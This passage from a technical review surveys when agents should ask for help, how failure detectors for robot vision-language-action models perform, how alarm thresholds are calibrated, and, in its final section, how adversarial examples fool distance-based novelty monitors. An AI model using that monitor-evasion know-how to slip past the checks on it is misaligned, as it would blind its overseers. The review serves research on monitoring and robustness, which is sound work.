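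The results are weaker evidence about feature distance in general. Deep SVDD was the only novelty detector in the benchmark, and Danesh and colleagues used its default settings. They took candidate thresholds for confidence from percentiles, but spaced the Deep SVDD thresholds evenly between the lowest and highest scores. If 99 percent of scores lie between 0 and 1 and the highest is 10, thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on make the agent ask either almost always or almost never. The paper's main text also says that the agent asks when the distance is large, while the appendix says that it asks when the anomaly score is below the threshold. This may be only a wording error, but if the code follows the appendix, the agent asked for help in the most familiar situations.

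The experts were computer programs, which may be more consistent than people, and every request for help carried the same penalty. The agents were small networks, most of them trained from scratch on a single game or puzzle. Features from a large pretrained model might represent a coin even if the coin had never affected the agent's reward.

### Other novelty triggers

Novelty worked better as a trigger in *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* (Biré, Kobanda and colleagues, 2024), a study of game bots that learn by imitation. During training, it determined when an expert should take over and demonstrate. The novelty score compares two networks. The first has fixed random weights and turns each game state into a list of numbers. The second learns to predict those numbers on familiar states. Its error is small on familiar states and tends to stay large on new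 ones. When the error exceeds a threshold, the expert takes control and keeps it until the error has stayed low for a set number of frames.

The table compares this method with Ensemble-DAgger, which hands over control when several trained policies disagree or when the agent's action differs too much from the expert's. A handover is one uninterrupted period of expert control.

| Method | Racing: success rate | Racing: handovers | Maze: success rate | Maze: handovers |
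|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial demonstrations only | 0.883 | none | 0.367 | none |
| Ensemble-DAgger | 0.952 | 2,785 | 0.626 | 2,871 |
| Novelty trigger | 0.944 | 368 | 0.717 | 1,214 |

In the racing game, the novelty trigger performed nearly as well as Ensemble-DAgger with about an eighth as many handovers. In the maze, it performed better than Ensemble-DAgger with fewer than half as many. The expert also did not have to supply an action at every step. With a human expert in the racing game, the novelty trigger performed about as well as a method in which the person watched constantly and decided when to step in, but it took much less of the person's time.

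Biré and colleagues measured novelty on the game state, not on the agent's own features. For the racing car, the state is a list of 22 numbers, including its position, speed and distance from obstacles. Almost any unusual value in the list matters for driving, which is not true of the pixels in a CoinRun background. Biré and colleagues warn that distracting detail could cause problems in games played from images. They did not test random handovers of the same number and length, so some of the benefit may have come from longer demonstrations rather than their timing.

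Engineers have also used Mahalanobis distance to switch between controllers. Saxena and Scheinker (2026), in *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems*, simulated a particle accelerator with 22 adjustable magnets. A learned controller sets the magnets quickly in familiar conditions, and a slower controller that needs no model of the machine takes over when the distance is too large. They computed the distance from three features of a separate network trained to compress and reconstruct familiar beam profiles. As one magnet moved out of place, the beam became more irregular and the distance rose to about 5 or 6, from a usual range of about 2 to 4. But the results do not show whether switching controllers improved the beam, or whether it worked better than switching at random.

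A trigger could also use the features of the agent's own policy network. *A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) fits one Gaussian to the features for each action and measures a state's Mahalanobis distance to the closest Gaussian. If the features are Gaussian, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the threshold. With two features, for example, a threshold of 5.99 on the squared distance would flag 5 percent of familiar states. The framework detects abnormal states, but it has not been tested as a trigger for asking for help, as Deep SVDD was in CoinRun, where the agent's results were compared with those from asking at random.

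Some changes are hard to detect from any single state. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew compared eight detectors, including Mahalanobis distance, on a simulated moon lander with nine kinds of fault. Several detectors reliably detected altered observations, but delayed observations and changes in the effects of actions were difficult to detect. A delayed position reading is still an ordinary position, so its distance from familiar positions may be small even while the lander steers wrongly.

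The nearest-neighbour rule of Plaut and colleagues is supported by proofs but not by a comparable game experiment. The threshold in their theory is T^(−1/(n+1)) for T rounds in n dimensions. For a million rounds, the threshold is 0.001 in one dimension but 0.97 in 500 dimensions. Even with a billion rounds, it would only fall to 0.96 in 500 dimensions.

### Help triggered by uncertainty

Two studies from 2026 used uncertainty instead of distance. In *When to ASK*, Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) let a game agent consult a language model in FrozenLake, where the player crosses a grid of ice without falling into holes. To measure uncertainty, they ran the agent's network 100 times, each time with a random fifth of its units switched off, and combined the disagreement between runs with the average uncertainty within each run. When the total exceeded a threshold, the language model chose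 the move, given a description of the nearby squares and the agent's proposed move.

On new maps of the same size as the training maps, help made almost no difference. An agent trained on 8 × 8 maps never reached the goal on 4 × 4 maps alone, but it succeeded 95 percent of the time with help from a language model of 32 or 72 billion parameters. In all of these smaller-map tests, however, it consulted the language model on every step, so the threshold did not separate steps that needed help from steps that didn't. The experiment shows that a good enough helper can let an agent succeed where it has lost its own competence, but not that uncertainty can identify when the agent needs help.

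How long each period of help lasts may matter as much as when it happens. In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars to cross junctions without traffic lights or signs. During training, a car could follow an expert when parts of its network gave different predictions of future reward, or when the worst outcomes it predicted for its chosen action varied widely. The table gives success rates in later tests without the expert.

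| Expert advice during training | Success, heavy traffic | Success, heaviest traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.670 | 0.553 |
| One step at a time | 0.673 | 0.527 |
| Five steps, then a five-step break | 0.735 | 0.607 |
| Same pattern, but available for 75% of training instead of 50% | 0.642 | 0.471 |

Advice for one step at a time was no better than none, perhaps because a single action shows so little of a manoeuvre. Advice for five steps at a time helped, but the gain was only slightly larger than the variation between runs, and making advice available for longer did harm. Abouelazm and colleagues did not compare these results with those from advice at random times, so they can't show how much the uncertainty measure contributed. Trinh and colleagues also gave help one step at a time, and they suggest studying longer periods of help, which would mean switching control back and forth less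 often.

An agent could also learn when help is worthwhile. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, used records of how useful past interventions had been and how much progress the robot had made alone to train a policy for requesting help. The policy reduced unnecessary alerts and helped novice supervisors without making experts perform worse. This approach targets the benefit of asking instead of how unfamiliar the situation is, but it needs records of earlier interventions, which will be scarce for kinds of situation the agent has never met.

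## Predicting when robot policies fail

Many robot arms now run on vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Engineers start from a network pretrained on images and text, then train it on recordings of robots performing tasks. The model receives camera images, the robot's current position and a written instruction, and outputs a short sequence of movements called an action chunk. The robot usually carries out only the first part of the chunk before the model generates a new one from new images.

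VLAs are much less reliable on tasks outside their training. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) puts typical success rates at 80 to 90 percent on familiar tasks and 30 to 60 percent on new ones. A robot that detected a coming failure could stop, back up or ask a person to take over. A failure detector reads the model's internal features each time the model plans, turns them into a score, and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold.

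Novelty alone is a poor reason to stop a general-purpose robot, because people want it to attempt new tasks. A detector that treated every new task as a failure would also interrupt the 30 to 60 percent of attempts that would have succeeded.

### Comparing a run with past successes and failures

Gu and colleagues began by plotting one VLA's features in two dimensions. Features from failing runs gathered in the same region, even when the tasks differed. In one run, the features stayed outside this region until the robot dropped a pot, and then moved into it. Failures on known tasks might therefore help a detector recognise failures on new ones.

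To test this, they stored the feature vectors from successful and failed runs and computed

score = d(e, successes) − d(e, failures)

Here e is the current feature vector, and d is either its Mahalanobis distance to a group or its average distance to the nearest stored vectors in that group. A vector at distance 6 from the successes and 2 from the failures scores 4, which is a warning. If the distances are reversed, the score is −4.

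These distances use labelled failures, unlike most of the novelty scores for image classifiers. They are closely related to probes. If the two groups shared one covariance matrix, the difference between the squared Mahalanobis distances would be a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, which is the form of a linear probe.

Gu and colleagues compared the distances with their own probe, SAFE-MLP. A small network turns each feature vector into a number between 0 and 1, and the detector adds up these numbers during the run. Training pushes the total up for failed runs and down for successful ones, so it requires a label only for how each run ended, not for when it went wrong.

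The table gives the AUROC for telling failed runs from successful ones in simulation. "Seen" means new runs of tasks the detector trained on, and "unseen" means tasks kept out of its training.

| VLA and benchmark | Mahalanobis, seen | Mahalanobis, unseen | Cosine neighbours, seen | Cosine neighbours, unseen | SAFE-MLP, seen | SAFE-MLP, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.620 | 0.589 | 0.671 | 0.695 | 0.727 | 0.735 |
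| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.936 | 0.838 | 0.921 | 0.846 | 0.901 | 0.804 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.771 | 0.743 | 0.758 | 0.703 | 0.735 | 0.733 |
| π0 (reproduction), SimplerEnv | 0.884 | 0.528 | 0.902 | 0.713 | 0.895 | 0.848 |
| Average | 0.803 | 0.675 | 0.813 | 0.739 | 0.814 | 0.780 |

On seen tasks, the three methods were practically tied. On unseen tasks, the probe had the best average, but Mahalanobis distance beat it on two of the four rows. Most of the probe's lead over cosine neighbours comes from SimplerEnv, where each test held out only one of four tasks per type of robot. Without that row, the averages are 0.757 for the probe and 0.748 for cosine neighbours. The VLA mattered more than the method: Mahalanobis distance ranged from 0.53, close to guessing, to 0.84 depending on the VLA.

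Scores based on the model's output probabilities averaged at most 0.62 on unseen tasks. In the games that Danesh and colleagues studied, output scores usually beat a feature distance, but that distance used no examples of failure, and the networks were much smaller. On a real robot arm with 13 tasks, SAFE-MLP again did best, and Euclidean nearest neighbours came second.

Subtracting one distance from the other also hides novelty. A vector at distance 20 from both groups scores 0, the middle of the scale, although the detector has no evidence about such a situation. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (Ho, Ginting and colleagues, 2026) kept the two comparisons separate for a robot that reads industrial gauges. It trained one video-prediction model on successful inspections and another on known failures, such as a partly hidden gauge. The system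 classifies a video that fits only the first model as a success, one that fits only the second as a known failure, and one that fits neither as novel. It was more than 90 percent accurate across the three categories, with glare, shadow and blur as the novel conditions. An agent could try a standard correction for a known failure and ask questions only about novel cases.

### Distance without examples of failure

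Collecting examples of failure can damage a robot or its surroundings, and no collection covers everything that might go wrong. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend a plain Mahalanobis distance as the default. It compares the VLA's last-layer features with those of its task fine-tuning data, and it needs no failure examples or further training.

They found that how the features are extracted matters a great deal. Many VLAs produce actions by flow matching, which starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into an action chunk. The last layer's features then depend on the random numbers as well as on what the robot sees. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 1 across ordinary scenes, and the random numbers add independent variation with a standard deviation of 2, bringing the total to √5, or about 2.24. A scene that shifts the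 feature by 3 is then only 1.3 standard deviations from the mean, instead of 3 without the added variation.

Seligmann and colleagues remove this variation by drawing one set of random numbers and reusing it for every feature extraction. They take the features at the first refinement step, where the random numbers follow the same distribution whatever the robot sees, so the fixed set is not unusual for any observation.

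They also fit a separate mean and covariance for each position in the chunk. The last layer produces one feature vector, or token, for each planned action, and a vector that is normal for the tenth action may be unusual for the first. The score is the largest squared Mahalanobis distance across positions, so one unusual position is enough to raise an alarm.

They graded detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores roughly the share of runs that fail. With a VLA called X-VLA, fitting one mean and covariance for all positions lowered the area from 1.00 to 0.67 on a kitchen task and from 0.98 to 0.74 on a task with a mixer. In a test with a different novelty detector on the VLA π0.5, using fresh random numbers instead of fixed ones, along with features from every refinement step, lowered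 the area by a similar amount, from 0.73 to 0.49.

The distance performed about as well as two novelty detectors that had to train extra networks on the same features. Averaged over six real tasks, its area was 0.91 on X-VLA, compared with 0.92 and 0.90 for the detectors, and 0.72 on π0.5, compared with 0.73 and 0.76. These results support the recommendation of Mahalanobis distance over more complicated novelty measures, but a simple check on the robot's actions was more accurate than all three. The check compares the overlapping parts of successive action chunks, because a robot that keeps changing its plan is often having difficulty. The table gives average areas.

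| VLA and tasks | Mahalanobis distance | Action consistency | Alarm if either is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA, six real tasks | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| π0.5, six real tasks | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| X-VLA, simulation | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| π0.5, simulation | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Seligmann and colleagues still favour the combination because the two signals detect different failures. Action consistency worked best when the robot made jerky movements. Distance worked better when the robot retried the same action endlessly, and it tended to detect failures earlier when accuracy was similar. Both can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because its features and movements may look normal.

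In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) used the opposite rule, raising an alarm only when the observations are novel and the policy is uncertain about its actions. To measure novelty, they applied random network distillation, the two-network method that Biré and colleagues used in games, to the policy's features. To measure uncertainty, they sampled many action chunks and estimated the entropy of the samples. This entropy rises when the samples form no clear groups, but stays low when they fall into a few distinct groups, such as grasping an object from the side or from above, even if the groups are far apart.

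Their reason was that novelty alone flags too many harmless situations. In tests on five tasks with changes such as differently sized blocks, one detector based on distance to clusters of familiar features flagged about 76 percent of successful runs. The next table shows how the alarm rule and threshold type affected their own detector.

| Alarm rule | Threshold | Failures caught (%) | Successes left alone (%) |
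|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals high | Varies during the run | 91 | 65 |
| Both signals high | Constant | 59 | 87 |
| Either signal high | Varies during the run | 100 | 5 |
| Either signal high | Constant | 93 | 43 |

Requiring both signals gave the better balance here, though the other rule's extra false alarms might be acceptable for a surgical robot. Römer and colleagues tested policies that were each trained for one task, and had not yet adapted the method to large VLAs.

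### Scene appearance and behaviour

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *ActProbe* against using internal features at all. They say these features mix the scene's appearance with the robot's behaviour, so a failure detector learns what failure looks like in its training scenes and does worse in other scenes.

This could weaken even a distance that uses failures. Suppose the first feature records the scene and the second records the behaviour, with 0 for normal and 1 for failing. The stored successes are (0, 0) and (10, 0), and the stored failures are (0, 1) and (10, 1). In a familiar scene, a failing robot at (0, 1) is at distance 1 from the nearest success and 0 from the nearest failure, so it scores 1 − 0 = 1. In a new scene, a robot failing in the same way at (5, 1) is at distance √26, or about 5.1, from the nearest success and 5 from the nearest failure, so it scores only about 5.1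 − 5 = 0.1. The score falls because the new scene is far from all the stored scenes, which makes the distances to success and failure nearly equal.

Huang and colleagues' detector, ActProbe, uses only two numbers from the robot's output: the disagreement between successive chunks and the overall size of the planned movements. A small network tracks these numbers over time, along with a summary of the written task. The table shows AUROCs from the first quarter of each run, averaged over the four combinations of VLA and benchmark that included unseen tasks.

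| Detector | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine neighbours (features) | 0.657 | 0.535 |
| SAFE-MLP (features) | 0.765 | 0.648 |
| ActProbe (actions) | 0.760 | 0.738 |

Both feature-based detectors lost about 12 points on unseen tasks, while ActProbe lost about 2. This fits the objection but doesn't prove it, because ActProbe also has far fewer inputs from which to learn accidental patterns. A direct test would change the scene while keeping the robot's behavior the same. Without the task description, ActProbe beat SAFE-MLP in only three of five categories of household task. Neither detector was ready for use on a real humanoid robot, where ActProbe judged 11 of 24 runs correctly and SAFE-MLP judged 5.

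In *FARM*, Pei, Luo and colleagues (2026) repeated many of Gu and colleagues' comparisons with another VLA, and the methods ranked differently. They cut all runs of a task to the same length, because failed runs often last longer and a detector could use length as a shortcut. Römer and colleagues found that scores added up over a whole run recognised failures mostly by its length. On three unseen tasks, a simple action-consistency score had the highest AUROC, at 0.671, followed by cosine neighbours at 0.640, Mahalanobis distance at 0.595 and SAFE-MLP at 0.571. On seen tasks, SAFE-MLP had reached 0.782 and action consistency only 0.612. There were only 150 runs on the unseen tasks, so small differences may be chance, but the results give no reason to expect a probe to transfer better than a distance.

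Pei and colleagues' own probe uses features from a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change. It was the best detector on seen tasks, at 0.836, but fell to 0.649 on unseen ones. A version trained on 446 simulated runs transferred unevenly to real robots, with an AUROC of 0.909 on one arm and 0.559 on another. Retraining the probe with labelled runs from each arm raised these figures to 0.957 and 0.758, so the features contained more information about failure than the original probe had extracted.

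### How conformal prediction sets an alarm threshold

A detector gets many chances to raise a false alarm during one run. If each of 100 steps had an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm, more than 99 percent of successful runs would trigger at least one. Engineers therefore need to control the false-alarm rate per run.

Conformal prediction does this with a set of successful runs that the detector did not train on. In the version that Huang and colleagues use, engineers record the highest score in each of these n calibration runs and sort the results. For a false-alarm limit α, the threshold is the k-th smallest, where

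k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 runs and α = 0.1, k is 90. A new successful run is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and only ten of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10 percent. With 12 runs and α = 0.05, k would be 13, but there is no thirteenth run, so the method sets an infinite threshold and the alarm never sounds. In the version Gu and colleagues use, the threshold changes during the run and equals the average score of successful runs at that point plus a margin.

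Like a percentile threshold for novelty, the guarantee limits only false alarms, so even random scores would satisfy it.

The guarantee assumes that the new run and the calibration runs are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. An unseen task breaks this assumption. If the highest score in each calibration run is between 1 and 5, and a new kitchen adds 3 to every score, many successful runs will cross a threshold of 5. Ho and colleagues expected lighting and equipment to change, so they treated their thresholds as chosen percentiles without a guarantee.

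### Early warnings on unseen tasks

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, tested both the detectors and the thresholds on progressively less familiar tasks. An AI model watched the videos and marked when each failed run went wrong, so that they could count only alarms that came in time. Their detector, VLA-TuG, is a probe trained on the steps before the run went wrong, because a probe trained on later steps learns to recognise the aftermath, such as an object already on the floor. On the larger simulated benchmark, LIBERO-X, other ways of labelling the steps lowered early detection by 24 to 50 percent on average.

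The next table gives the percentage of failures caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40 percent. Random alarms would catch at most about 20 percent. Both distance scores are the distance to successes minus the distance to failures, as in Gu and colleagues' study.

| Test | Mahalanobis, seen | Mahalanobis, unseen | Euclidean neighbours, seen | Euclidean neighbours, unseen | VLA-TuG, seen | VLA-TuG, unseen |
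|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 85.7 | 40.2 | 73.1 | 24.2 | 75.1 | 47.9 |
| LIBERO-10, GR00T | 70.7 | 29.2 | 56.0 | 23.1 | 70.5 | 47.4 |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 69.6 | 30.6 | 70.5 | 28.5 | 67.9 | 40.2 |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations | 64.4 | 22.3 | 65.4 | 19.7 | 67.0 | 47.0 |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 71.2 | 15.9 | 68.5 | 19.0 | 67.8 | 39.0 |
| Real robot | 43.0 | 19.6 | 45.1 | 8.3 | 47.6 | 25.8 |

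On seen tasks, the distances matched the probe and sometimes beat it. On LIBERO-X, Mahalanobis distance got steadily worse as the unseen tasks became less familiar, and it did worse than random alarms when the robot needed a skill missing from the detector's training. An agent using distance to decide when to ask for help would therefore have no reliable warning when it most needed help.

VLA-TuG also lost much of its accuracy on unseen tasks, and on the real robot it did only slightly better than random alarms could. ActProbe scored 14 to 30 on unseen simulated tasks, worse than in its developers' tests. These results do not directly test Seligmann and colleagues' distance, because Podolinsky and colleagues took features from a middle part of the network and averaged them over each camera image and the instruction. Averaging may remove the differences between positions that made Seligmann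 and colleagues' distance work.

An early alarm leaves time for a correction. In one simulated run, VLA-TuG paused a robot that was about to put a bowl in the wrong compartment, and a nudge to the gripper led to success. Podolinsky and colleagues presented such cases as demonstrations and did not measure how often the corrections helped.

They chose their thresholds with a method called Learn-then-Test, which sets a limit on false alarms and a minimum for failures caught in time. It accepts a threshold only if the calibration results would be very unlikely under a threshold that violated either target. For example, suppose the limit is 20 percent and 8 of 100 successful runs set off an alarm. If the true false-alarm rate were 20 percent, the chance of 8 or fewer alarms would be less than 1 in 1,000. If no threshold passes, the method returns none.

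They compared it with two conformal methods in 14 experiments on LIBERO-X. The table shows how often the false-alarm limit held on unseen tasks.

| False-alarm limit | Learn-then-Test | Conformal, constant threshold | Conformal, varying threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No threshold given | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| 15% | 6 of 7 | 2 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| 20% | 5 of 7 | 3 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| 30% | 6 of 7 | 0 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
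| 40% | 6 of 10 | 0 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| 50% | 4 of 10 | 0 of 14 | 0 of 14 |

Podolinsky and colleagues summarize this as up to 86 percent for their method and at most 21 percent for the others. The 86 percent figure excludes the experiments in which Learn-then-Test gave no threshold, which may have been harder, and the 21 percent figure excludes several better results for the conformal methods. The 14 experiments also used only ten different sets of unseen tasks.

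Some of Learn-then-Test's advantage comes from stricter thresholds. With a limit of 20 percent, it gave false alarms on 15.5 percent of successful runs on unseen tasks and caught 37.0 percent of failures in time, while the constant conformal threshold gave 37.2 percent false alarms and caught 61.8 percent of failures. With a limit of 10 percent, the conformal method gave 15.6 percent false alarms and caught 35.3 percent of failures, almost the same as Learn-then-Test at 20 percent. The averages cover different sets of experiments, so the match is approximate. Learn-then-Test still has the advantage of abstaining when the calibration data cannot support both targets.

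The two targets also give a minimum for the share of alarms that are real:

βπ / (βπ + α(1 − π))

Here α is the limit on false alarms, β the minimum share of failures caught in time, and π the share of runs that fail. About 58 percent of the LIBERO-X runs failed. With α = 0.20 and β = 0.35, at least 71 percent of alarms would be real. If a more reliable robot failed in only 5 percent of its runs, the same targets would guarantee that only about 8 percent of alarms were real, so most of its requests for help could be unnecessary.

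## How adversarial examples defeat distance measures

In most of the tests so far, nobody was trying to fool the monitor. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model mishandle it. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made image classifiers fail with changes that people could hardly see. They searched for the change that most increased a network's error, and the same change could also make a second network fail, even though it was trained on different images.

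Adversarial examples can break the link between distance and competence in three ways:

| Kind of failure | Change to the image | Change to the features | Effect on a distance monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| False novelty | Barely visible | Large, away from familiar data | Flags an image that the model knows |
| Feature matching | Barely visible | Large, towards an unrelated familiar image | Lets the image pass as familiar |
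| Excessive invariance | Large, with a new meaning | Almost none | Misses the change |

Making a familiar input look novel is usually the least dangerous kind of attack. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, altered a familiar photograph of a crab to raise its novelty score from about 1,000 to about 2,800, a typical score for unfamiliar images. An agent with a mentor would only ask an unnecessary question, although an attacker could trigger enough of these questions to overwhelm the mentor.

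Tiny changes can have large effects because an image has so many pixels. Suppose a feature is a weighted sum of 100,000 pixel values, and each weight is 0.01 or −0.01. If each value changes by 0.004, about one step on the usual 255-step brightness scale, and the directions are random, the feature typically moves by about 0.013. If every change follows the sign of its weight, the feature moves by 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.004 = 4. The fast gradient sign method, a common attack, applies this idea to a whole network by calculating how a score responds to each pixel, then moving every pixel slightly in the direction that helps the attacker.

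### Matching another image's features

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, showed how closely an altered image can match the features of an unrelated one. They started with two images, a source and a guide, and looked for an image x that would

minimize ‖h(x) − h(guide)‖², with every pixel value of x within δ of the source

Here h(x) is the feature vector at a chosen layer. The altered image has to look like the source to a person but give the rest of the network nearly the same input as the guide does.

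With δ = 10 on a scale from 0 to 255, the change was almost invisible. In the last hidden layer of CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier, the distance to the guide fell to an average of 12 percent of its original value. Even with δ = 5, it fell to 32 percent. The search did not use class labels, but in a test on 100 random pairs with δ = 10, the network gave 95 percent of the altered images the guide's label and none of them the source's.

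Suppose a driving agent asks for help when the distance to the nearest stored feature vector exceeds 2. One stored vector, at (0, 0), represents an empty road. A road blocked by an unfamiliar obstacle has features (6, 8), at distance 10 from the empty road and even farther from everything else, so the agent asks for help. An attacker then alters the image slightly, which moves its features to (0.72, 0.96) and cuts the distance to the empty road from 10 to 1.2. The agent now drives on without asking for help, although a person would see the obstacle just as clearly as before.

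A different distance formula might still detect the remaining gap of 1.2. If familiar features had a standard deviation of only 0.2 in that direction, the Mahalanobis distance would be 6. But an attacker who knows the formula can minimize that distance instead.

Sabour and colleagues also checked whether the altered images were outliers in feature space. In 71 percent of pairs, the altered image had the same three nearest neighbours as its guide. When the researchers modelled the guide's neighbourhood as a Gaussian, the altered images fitted it well. Images altered only to change the predicted label fitted their surroundings much less well, so a detector that catches these ordinary attacks could still miss feature matching.

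The weighted-sum example does not fully explain these results. When Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with a linear approximation around the source image, they could not bring the distance below about 80 percent of its original value. Networks with random weights were about as easy to manipulate as trained ones when the weight matrices were orthonormal (roughly, when they preserve lengths and angles). The weakness may therefore come partly from the structure of the networks, in which case more training data alone would not remove it. However, the method often failed on low-resolution images and handwritten digits unless the changes were visible.

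Face recognition systems can store an average feature vector for each person and accept a new photograph if its features are close enough to that average. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (Rozsa, Günther and Boult, 2016) tested this approach by altering photographs of 12 people to impersonate each of about 2,620 others. The distance thresholds allowed only one false match per 1,000 ordinary comparisons between different people. Systems using Euclidean or cosine distance were still easier to fool than the original network's own classifier, so a distance check is not necessarily safer than the classifier it monitors.

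### Changes that the network ignores

A network can also fail by responding too little. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, define an invariance-based adversarial example as an altered input x* for which

G(x*) = G(x), but o(x*) ≠ o(x)

where G is the output of some layer and o is the answer that a person or another reliable judge would give. The meaning has changed, but the network's numbers have not.

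To create such images, Jacobsen and colleagues built a classifier that can run backwards. It turns an image into a list of numbers and can recover the exact image from that list. The first 1,000 numbers are scores for the ImageNet classes, and only these determine the classification. The researchers combined the class scores of one image with the remaining numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The picture it produced looked like the second image but had exactly the same class scores as the first. The network was about as accurate as a standard ResNet-18. A search similar to Sabour and colleagues' produced nearly the same effect in an ordinary ResNet-152.

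A network can be highly accurate and still miss changes that alter the correct answer. In another experiment, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a point lay on a 100-dimensional sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 10. It was 100 percent accurate, yet they could move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing its answers. A classifier that read only the first 50 coordinates, for example, would almost never be wrong, because the squares of those coordinates add up to about 0.5 for a random point on the inner sphere and about 50 for one on the outer sphere. But changing only the other 50 coordinates could move a point to the outer sphere without changing the classifier's answer.

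Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training objective, which gives a network no reason to use further evidence about the class once it has enough to answer correctly. They add a second classifier that tries to predict the class from the ignored numbers, and train the main network to prevent this. Information about the class then has to go into the class scores. They prove that the scores keep all of this information after a shift if certain conditions hold, one of which is that the shift does not make the ignored numbers more informative about the class.

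A distance monitor that compares only class scores cannot detect the altered images. In the reversible network, a distance that included the ignored numbers could detect the images, because those numbers had changed. An ordinary network may already have discarded the relevant information by the layer where the distance is measured.

The same image can be an example of both feature matching and excessive invariance. Sabour and colleagues altered a photograph of a car so that it looked barely different, but its features moved far from the original's and almost matched those of a photograph of a dog. The altered photograph also shows excessive invariance, because it had almost the same features as the dog photograph despite completely different content.

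### Can distance detect adversarial examples?

Lee and colleagues proposed using Mahalanobis distance to detect adversarial examples as well as novel inputs. They summed the distances from several layers, using weights learned from examples of attacks. The table gives the AUROC for separating altered images from ordinary ones, using a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The basic iterative method repeats the fast gradient sign step, while DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack search for very small changes that alter the predicted label.

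| Attack | Weights learned from the same attack | Weights learned from fast gradient sign only |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Basic iterative method | 0.996 | 0.989 |
| DeepFool | 0.916 | 0.781 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.958 | 0.939 |

These are good results, especially for attacks the detector had not seen. But all four attack methods were designed to fool the classifier, not to keep the Mahalanobis distance small.

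*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers, first against attackers who did not know about the detector and then against attackers who did. The second group defeated all ten detectors.

One of the ten detectors was close to a nearest-neighbour score. It measured the density of training images around a new image's features in the last hidden layer, using only images of the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, it failed even against attackers who did not know about it, because 80 percent of the altered images had a higher density than the originals. On handwritten digits, it detected ordinary attacks. Carlini and Wagner then added a penalty for low density to the attack's objective and found images that fooled both the classifier and the detector, but the average size of the change rose from 2.05 to 3.81, at which point people could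 begin to notice it. Attackers with only 5 percent of the training data could build their own copy of the density score and do just as well.

Another detector was a small network that took features from an inner layer as input. It caught 99 percent of examples from simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, it caught 81 percent but also flagged 28 percent of ordinary images. Attackers who targeted the detector directly evaded it with changes that were still invisible.

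The most resistant detector switched off random parts of the network and checked whether the answer stayed the same. Attackers had to make changes about five times larger to fool it on CIFAR-10, but people still could not see the changes.

The Mahalanobis detector did not exist when Carlini and Wagner ran their tests, but an attacker can calculate how each pixel affects its score, which is the property that made most of the detectors they tested vulnerable. Lee and colleagues do this calculation when they shift each input slightly to reduce its distance before scoring it. An attacker could use the same calculation to make an altered image look familiar. The results from Lee and colleagues therefore support using distance against attackers who are unaware of the detector, but not against those who know how it works.

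### Attacks on strong novelty detectors

Fort tested whether better features would solve the problem. The main detector used a large vision transformer, pretrained on a broad collection of images and then trained on CIFAR-100. On unaltered images, it was slightly better than people at telling CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10. Fort then altered 128 novel images to reduce their novelty scores, changing each pixel value by at most 1/255 of its full range.

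| Score | Novel images | AUROC before attack | AUROC after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | CIFAR-10 | 0.943 | 0.275 |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.413 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | 0.971 | 0.718 |
| Mahalanobis distance | House numbers | 0.994 | 0.345 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | House numbers | 0.972 | 0.432 |

After the attack, every score except relative distance on CIFAR-10 usually ranked the altered images as more familiar than real images from familiar classes. A detector based on CLIP, which compares images with the names of familiar and unfamiliar classes, did even worse, with its AUROC falling from 0.947 to below 0.10.

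The house numbers were the easiest novel images to detect before the attack, but after it Mahalanobis distance did worse on them than on CIFAR-10. A large distance between two sets of ordinary images therefore does not guarantee a safety margin against an attacker. Relative Mahalanobis distance held up much better than the plain version on CIFAR-10, but only slightly better on the house numbers.

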